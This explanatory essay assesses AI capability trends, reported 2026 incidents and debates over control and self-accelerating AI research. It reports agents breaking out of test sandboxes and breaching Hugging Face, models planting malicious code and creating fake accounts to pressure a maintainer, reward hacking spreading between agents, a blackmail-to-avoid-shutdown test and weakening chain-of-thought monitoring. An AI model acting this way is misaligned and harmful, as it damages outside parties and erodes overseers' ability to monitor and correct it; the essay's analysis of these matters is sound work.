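METR's tasks differ from ordinary jobs in ways that better statistics would not fix. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has full instructions and a result that a program can score. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 27-hour horizon in software therefore cannot be used as an estimate for law or nursing.

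The people METR times are also new to the task. An employee who knows the project might finish much faster, so METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

The checkable answers in METR's tasks may matter most, because developers also train models on such problems. Models may therefore improve fastest on the tasks that METR can measure most easily. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it might not have sped up as much on work with less checkable answers. METR's own experiments support that caution, because agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

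METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time.

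Data from inside AI companies show how agents perform on real work rather than tests. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

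The author and investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, and estimates that METR's method would give the same models horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam calculated those longer horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and METR did not measure them.

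Naam discusses three replies: the index may be the wrong one, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. The last could matter a great deal at the 80% level, because if more than a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect system would not reach 80% at any task length.

The insiders' argument depends more on whether the gap between METR's tests and real work is growing than on how large it is. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be about 18 months behind METR's tests, which would delay the dangers insiders warn about but not remove them. If it doubles more slowly, the delay grows every month. Naam finds that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, but four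 months at one company is limited evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows success rates on researchers' tasks generally rising from January to July, at several levels of difficulty.

The objection about messy work also weakens some warnings more than others. Much of a manager's or a teacher's work isn't scored automatically, so METR's chart is little help in predicting when AI could do it. METR's tasks are a much better guide to cybercrime, because an attacker who sets an agent to break into a computer finds out at once whether it worked.

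### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics gives a separate view of the speed, because it does not depend on METR's tasks or on timing anybody. In July 2025 the best model scored about 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems. By September 2026 the best score was 97.6%, as QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Models also solved problems that nobody had solved before. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. A computer can check the proof line by line, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October OpenAI had posted an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly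 4,000 problems it had been given, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*.

These results are hard to dismiss as products of an artificial test. Like METR's tasks, however, they cover only work that is easy to check, and few kinds of work are easier to check than a proof.

### Capability without autonomy

Alpöge guided Claude for much of the way to the Riemann proof, while OpenAI's model worked on most of its problems from a single prompt. Both cases required great capability, meaning what a system can do when given a task, but they differed in autonomy, meaning how much it does without human direction. A chess program can beat every human player but does nothing until someone starts a game, while a robot lawnmower with very modest abilities can work alone all afternoon.

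Working alone over many steps is partly a separate skill, because the agent has to notice and fix its own mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which early errors made later ones more likely in models that did not reason before acting. In its reasoning mode, the Chinese model Qwen3 stayed relatively accurate even at the hundredth step. But asking a model to reconsider a correct answer can lead it to give a wrong one.

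Nobody helps the agent in METR's tests, but OpenAI's researchers often intervene in their agents' work. Over six months of 2026, more than half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks at OpenAI included at least one human intervention. Agents may finish long tasks much less often when nobody corrects them along the way. At Anthropic, the average number of times employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over four months in the second half of 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

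### What people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how much autonomy users allow AI agents. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stayed at about 45 seconds through late 2025 and early 2026, with little change. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived.

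The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements all contributed. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". If this is right, autonomy could keep rising for a while even if capability stopped growing.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the settings. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Many had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong.

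Anthropic also studied nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, as when an agent emailed a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions in simple work but only 67% in complex work, where mistakes may be hardest to spot.

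These percentages are rough. Claude itself classified the actions, some of them were probably tests, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. The data are also nearly a year old. In June 2026 the combined running time of agents in OpenAI's research organisation overtook its staff's working time, and by mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Staff still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

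Use of AI agents has since spread well beyond programmers. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, Fortune, December 2026). Their main competitor is Meta's Muse. In October Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026). The number of accounts doesn't measure how much people let the agents do. But emails and purchases are harder to undo than file edits, and many of the new users have no practice supervising an agent.

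Agents also do things that nobody asked for, sometimes by design. Dots can act without waiting for a request, and Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Other unrequested actions, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, break limits that people meant to set. An agent's capability and its permissions both affect how much harm such actions can do. An agent that runs unattended with a credit card has many more chances to take a harmful action than one that needs approval for every step.

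### Is autonomy a choice?

An optimist can reply that growing autonomy, unlike growing capability, results from product decisions that companies and users could reverse. A company cannot easily remove what a model has learned, but it can require approval before every purchase or disconnect the agent from email.

Supervision uses up the time that agents are supposed to save. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 15 seconds to check each one, checking takes 50 minutes of every hour. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to one human workday, each person would have more than two and a half hours of checking to do every hour. A company that insisted on approving every step would lose most of the benefit, and its customers could move to a competitor that didn't. Product design already reflects this pressure. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes features in Claude Code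 and OpenAI's Codex that let agents work through a queue of jobs while people practise "management by exception", stepping in only when something fails.

Companies could instead require human approval only for irreversible actions. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the person approving them would see fewer than two requests an hour from the agent in the example. That would take very little staff time, so a company could do it even in a competitive market. It would work only if the software could recognise irreversible actions in advance, and it would miss a series of steps that are harmless one by one but harmful together. Anthropic's study could not detect such a series either, because it examined each action in isolation.

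Commercial pressure therefore makes close supervision of every step unlikely to last. A few firm limits on the most important actions are still possible, but they protect people only if agents follow them.

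## Whether AI systems are becoming harder to control

The second premise of the insiders' argument is that developers' methods for controlling AI systems are not keeping up with what the systems can do. Control means people's ability to see what a system is doing, correct it and stop it. It usually depends both on training the system to respect limits, known as alignment, and on monitoring it and blocking actions it should not take.

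### Why good behaviour may not carry over

Developers have to instil a rule in a language model through training because they cannot code it in directly, as they could in ordinary software. Many different parameter settings would score equally well on the same training examples.

A developer might penalise an agent whenever it deletes a user's files or sends an email without permission, until it stops doing both. The agent may have learned to respect other people's property and the limits of its instructions, or only to avoid those two acts. The developer cannot tell which from the training results, because the agent would behave the same way in both cases. The difference would appear later, when the agent came across another company's password during its work and could use it without permission.

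This problem, called generalisation, affects value alignment more than goal alignment. A developer can test whether a model tries to do its task by giving it tasks and checking the results. Values matter most when instructions conflict or don't cover a situation, and no set of tests can include every such case. Pachocki adds that future systems must hold to human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. This is especially hard to check because developers are supervising the model whenever they test it.

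Pachocki admits that the line between the two kinds of alignment can be blurry, because a system that truly cared about a goal would try to work out the intention behind it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skill, and they tried extremely hard to get a good score. If the score was the goal, they were well aligned with it, but the testers wanted to know how well the agents could solve the problems, and stolen answers could not show that.

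Both main ways of training a model to have good values have this problem. When developers reward good behaviour, a grader, usually another AI model, compares the model's actions with a written statement of how it should behave. The grader can judge only what the model does in situations that come up in training.

Developers who instead steer a model toward the well-behaved characters in its pretraining text don't have to foresee every situation, because the model can often work out what such a character would do in a new one. But the later training Pachocki warns about, on very hard tasks, can undo this steering. If a model earns reward by bending a rule, training strengthens the reasoning that led it to do so, even if that reasoning sounds principled. For example, a model might conclude that its target is probably fake, so attacking it would hurt nobody. Pachocki describes this as reasoning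 "in a motivated way" and thinks another company's model probably did it during the summer's incidents.

### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI's main check on how its training has generalized is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means looking for unwanted aims in the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

The method depends on leaving that reasoning alone during training. If a developer rewards only the final result, the model has no direct incentive to omit bad plans from its written reasoning. If the developer also penalised bad plans wherever they appeared, the model might stop making them or only stop writing them down. Pachocki says OpenAI has therefore tried not to supervise the reasoning. When it released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. Even under ideal conditions, the method covers only behaviour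 that a model has to think through in writing, so it could miss a bad habit that takes no thought.

Pachocki blames the method's declining reliability on several changes. Agents now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other agents. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, and that supervision can shape the reasoning as well. Models are also becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining has made models much smarter without any written reasoning, so they may leave no written trace of plans that earlier models had to work out in writing.

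*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Says No Lab Has Solved Alignment* (Park, 2026) describes a "monitorability collapse" in the system card (the published safety report) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Red Alert* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discusses a news report that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. He points out that OpenAI has admitted that better monitoring might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

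Pachocki thinks the decline may not be permanent. He hopes to combine reading models' written reasoning with monitors that directly access activity inside the network. Still, he expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far monitoring can be trusted. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* also reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents.

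### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began with a routine test in July. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can turn known security flaws into working attacks (OpenAI, 2026). It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents worked in an isolated network without direct access to the internet. They found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

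METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research, describes a hack that AI agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

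According to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face initially reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. A fuller account on 27 July added findings about customers' content, as Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents also entered four accounts on other companies' services.

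OpenAI concluded that the models had been "hyperfocused" on the test and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. In its technical report, OpenAI discusses the episode under reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. It also lists persistence as a valuable trait that can make misalignment worse. This is difficult for developers because agents need persistence to finish the long tasks that METR measures.

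Nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. In August it found a fourth case, from January, among transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

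In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that lost credentials, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In another case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it identified the account it had reached as unconnected to the exercise.

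Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Mythos 5's recklessness concerned Anthropic most, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

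The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident in July during a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' hacking filters off, TechSpot reports. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in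 UK cyber test*.

At first the institute could not tell how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It later replayed the situation with different instructions and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often said attacking would be harmful. Pachocki's account of weak value alignment would predict this mismatch between the model's stated principles and its actions. But the model may not have believed the warning, because a tester can also write "this person is real" into a fictional scenario.

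These cases do not give a general rate of misbehaviour. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is fewer than one case per hundred million transcripts, but most of those runs probably gave the model no chance to attack an outside system. The search first checked for signs of internet access, and only 9.2 million transcripts went on to closer review. In the UK test, where Mythos 5 had internet access and a hacking task in every run, its rate of misbehaviour was 21%.

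### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, but OpenAI's agents worked together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) suggests that working together can change how agents behave. Vaid preregistered 17 experiments, recording the plan before seeing the results, and ran them with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents.

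Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat in front of the other agents did little to stop them from cheating. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Cheating can therefore be common in teams of agents even when it is rare in individual tests. If one agent in a hundred cheats when working alone, a team of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one cheater, assuming the agents act independently. Vaid's results suggest that many of the others may then copy it. The experiments measured cheating on tasks, not attacks on outsiders, so they do not show whether agents would copy more dangerous conduct as readily.

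The finding also complicates the argument about how well training carries over from one task to another. Cheating did so easily in these experiments, but developers struggle to make good conduct carry over.

### Signs of progress

Developers have made progress too. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, and credits long-running work at OpenAI. Astra may well behave better, but his essay gives no figure for the improvement. He also says that reading the reasoning of this class of models has become less reliable, which leaves OpenAI less able to check how well Astra behaves.

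Results from the UK institute's replay were also mixed. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. Attacks may have fallen because training improved or because the models behave well when they detect a test. To tell which, researchers would need scenarios that the models cannot distinguish from real work, and these become harder to write as models improve.

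*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) gives better evidence that alignment training can carry over to situations unlike those it covered. Working at Anthropic with older Claude models, the researchers trained one to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour on a test built from fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

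That last result suggests that a company could report a large improvement in safety scores by training a model on cases close to its own test, even if the model was no safer elsewhere.

In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging account. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over in some older models, while Lindsey describes how such efforts often turn out. Together they count against both the claim that alignment is hopeless and the claim that developers already know how to do it reliably.

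### Harder to control, or falling behind?

Business Insider summarized its five former insiders as describing systems that grow "harder to control". Taken literally, this means that people have less control over the newest models than over earlier ones. The insiders' argument needs only the weaker claim that control has not improved as fast as capability, which can be true even if each model behaves better than the last.

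Anthropic called Claude Mythos its "best-aligned" model to date and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, Transformer reports in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but is hired to take clients to more dangerous places.

If a company's old agent does something harmful in one task out of 10,000 and its new agent does so in one out of 40,000, the new agent is four times as safe per task. But if the company also gives the new agent 20 times as many tasks, it will have five times as many harmful events. Each event may also be worse, because a more capable agent can do more damage before anyone stops it.

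The evidence from 2026 supports the weaker claim well, but its support for the stronger one varies by aspect of control. The models' conduct appears to be improving, at least in comparisons by OpenAI and the UK institute. Reading their reasoning is becoming less reliable in absolute terms, which is a loss of control. Containment also becomes harder as agents improve at hacking, because a stronger agent may get through a barrier that held a weaker one.

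### Careless testers

Many critics accept that the incidents happened but blame the people who ran the tests. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) calls OpenAI's experiments reckless. He argues that millions of software developers use agents every day with minimal trouble, but that OpenAI added dangerous features to this common technology, removed restrictions and ran a large number of agents with poor containment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

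Newport thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence, and that the companies take such risks because they believe they are racing to create it. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, takes a similar view of an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Korman thinks the real danger is mundane, and that the companies' fixation on a godlike machine makes it worse.

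Considerable evidence points to negligence. OpenAI's agents had been passing messages to one another in unexpected ways since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's own technical report says that the company's product safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe. According to The Record, the UK institute acknowledged that its "evaluation design choices" had partly enabled its incident. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks in that test "entirely unsurprising", given that the institute had left internet access on and turned the hacking filters off.

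Negligence explains how the agents reached real systems better than it explains what they did there. An agent assigned to test one system should not break into another, even if someone left it open. The agent has a better excuse if it was told that everything it could reach was simulated, which is roughly what Claude's instructions said in Anthropic's four cases. That excuse is weaker in the UK replay, where a warning that the target was real made no difference. The internal Anthropic model stopped when it recognised its mistake, which shows that an agent can do better under similar conditions.

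Newport is probably right that ordinary precautions, such as acting on the June alert, would have prevented much of the harm. It is less clear whether they will be enough for stronger agents, because a company cannot fix a flaw that nobody has discovered. OpenAI had isolated its test, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and escaped through it.

Even if negligence were the whole explanation, it would be little reassurance, because control depends on people as well as machines. A company that ignores alarms because it is in a hurry has less control over its agents than its technology allows. Newport himself concludes that the companies seem incapable of reform and calls for outside intervention. His argument counts mainly against the warnings of extinction and does little to weaken the claim that control is lagging.

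### Intelligence and the desire for power

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes a different step in the argument, the inference that very intelligent machines would want to take over. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) criticizes *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until alignment looks solved and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, 2026).

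Pinker has argued for years that intelligence is an ability to reach goals and does not supply them. Humans compete for dominance because natural selection shaped them that way. AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, according to a passage quoted in the introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. In remarks reposted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he adds that a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and give it power.

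He is right that intelligence alone does not imply ambition. Amodei, whose warning is among the gravest, also rejects the idea that training must produce a desire for power. The usual reply is that a system without such a desire could still seek power because power helps with its task. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complain that Pinker overlooks instrumental convergence, the idea that many goals call for the same means. Money, access to computers and staying switched on are useful whether the goal is to cure a disease or to win at chess.

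OpenAI's agents did this on a small scale. To solve the hacking problems they had been set, they acquired internet access, other people's credentials and an account to store data in. They pursued one narrow goal at the expense of others their developer cared about, so Pinker's confidence that nobody would build such a system looks misplaced. But he also said nobody would give it power, and OpenAI did not intend to. Afterwards it deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. There is no sign that the agents pursued anything beyond the answers to the test, and the incident does not show that a stronger system would go from using other people's credentials to subduing humanity.

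Pinker also argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that each generation of models has been better than the last across many skills, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. Pachocki's view is more modest and harder to dispute. He thinks AI need not surpass people at everything to be very dangerous, only at enough things, possibly including hacking.

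Pinker and his opponents disagree less than the tone of their quarrel suggests. His earlier *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" but acknowledges in its subtitle that the dangers of AI are real. Robbins observes that both men consider AI dangerous and think governments should regulate it but not ban it.

### Reading too much into experiments

Other critics doubt the research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Those researchers were too ready to see human traits in their animals, relied heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies of scheming.

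The criticism applies well to tests like the one Amodei cites, in which Claude blackmailed fictional employees to avoid a shutdown. The testers wrote a story that contained a threat, a secret and an opportunity. A model that has learned from many stories may continue this one in the expected way without having any lasting aim of its own. To find out, researchers need to compare how often the model resorts to blackmail when it faces a shutdown with how often it does so when it faces none.

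Some work from 2026 meets this standard better. Vaid preregistered his experiments and compared agents exposed to cheating with agents that were not. The UK institute changed the information Mythos 5 had about its target and measured whether the attack rate fell. The incidents also differ from the blackmail tests because the testers were trying to measure hacking skill, not to provoke misconduct against outsiders.

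The critics' point still applies to how people describe those incidents. "Dishonesty" and "motivated reasoning" describe human states of mind, and nobody has shown that a model has them in the human sense. The UK institute's phrase, "potentially deceptive behaviors", was more careful. The choice of words made no practical difference to the engineers at Hugging Face, who had to shut out the agents regardless of the agents' internal states.

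The reason a model attacks matters for predicting what agents will do next. If it is playing a role in what it treats as a game, convincing evidence that the victim is real should stop it. If training has made it pursue its task regardless of the harm to others, such evidence will have less effect. Anthropic's research model stopped when it found such evidence for itself, but Mythos 5 attacked just as often after testers told it the target was real.

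## Whether AI will speed up its own development

If AI improves quickly but at a steady rate, a government can estimate when a dangerous capability will arrive and plan backwards from that date. The third premise of the insiders' argument is that AI will speed up its own development. If they are right, such estimates will overstate the time left. A regulator who expects four years of warning based on past progress might get two, and would find this out only after much of that time had passed.

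AI could also speed up protective work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could do safety research and help secure critical infrastructure. Such a speedup is plausible for work that people do on computers, but much less so for laws and treaties, which are slow mainly because people have to agree on them.

### The feedback loop

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several things, according to a 2026 note for METR by two of the people who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Some mean any process in which AI's abilities help to improve AI further. Others reserve the term for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for AI development that needs no people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." But progress could keep accelerating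 while people still do part of the work, so the insiders' premise could come true well before Anthropic's definition is met.

The loop runs roughly like this:

1. An agent writes the code for a possible improvement to training, along with tests of whether it helps.
2. The agent runs experiments. It starts small training runs, watches for crashes, fixes bugs and collects the results.
3. People, and to some extent agents, study the results and propose what to try next.
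4. The company combines the changes that worked in a large training run. The new model is better at coding, running experiments and proposing ideas, and the loop starts again.

AI has taken over more work in coding than in any other area. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses this figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half goes no faster, a standard economic formula gives 8^½ × 1^½, or about 2.8 times as much output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of the new lines were padding, the same formula would give twice as much output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

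Agents also do much of the routine work of running experiments. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company's computing power had grown too. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and one team ended its sessions.

People still make most of the decisions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Staff also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples by gathering the low-hanging fruit and leaving the higher apples to people. If the comparison is right,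 a company may see a large gain when a new agent arrives and then a smaller one, until a later model can do harder tasks.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition covers coding and experiments but not choosing what to study. It also doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, and OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with long tasks. Such an intern makes researchers more productive without replacing them. OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

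### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Whether AI improvements come faster and faster depends on two numbers. Suppose each improvement makes AI research *a* times as fast, but the next improvement takes *b* times as much research because researchers find the easy ones first. If one improvement takes *T* months, the next takes *T* × *b*/*a* months. The time between improvements therefore shrinks if *a* is larger than *b* and grows if *a* is smaller.

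| Improvement | Loop speeds up (*a* = 1.5, *b* = 1.2) | Loop fades (*a* = 1.2, *b* = 1.5) | No help from AI (*a* = 1, *b* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9.6 | 15 | 18 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 18.8 | 27 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 29.3 | 60.8 |
| Total | 40 months | 98 months | 158 months |

A planner who assumed every improvement would take 12 months, like the first, would expect five to take five years. In the accelerating case they take three years and four months. If the acceleration continued for ever, infinitely many improvements would fit into five years, which is impossible. At some point *a* must fall or *b* must rise, but the model does not show when, or how capable AI would be by then.

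In the fading case, AI cuts the time researchers need for five improvements from 158 months to 98, but each improvement still takes longer than the one before. Evidence that AI makes researchers faster therefore doesn't settle whether progress will keep accelerating. An AI that did all the research itself could also be in a fading loop if good ideas became scarce quickly enough.

The table assumes that a company's staff and computing power stay the same. In practice, companies add to both, so progress can speed up for a while even when the loop would fade without those additions.

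### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

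METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

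The result depends a good deal on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

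METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would mean AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The *AI 2027* scenario reached that speedup five months later.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

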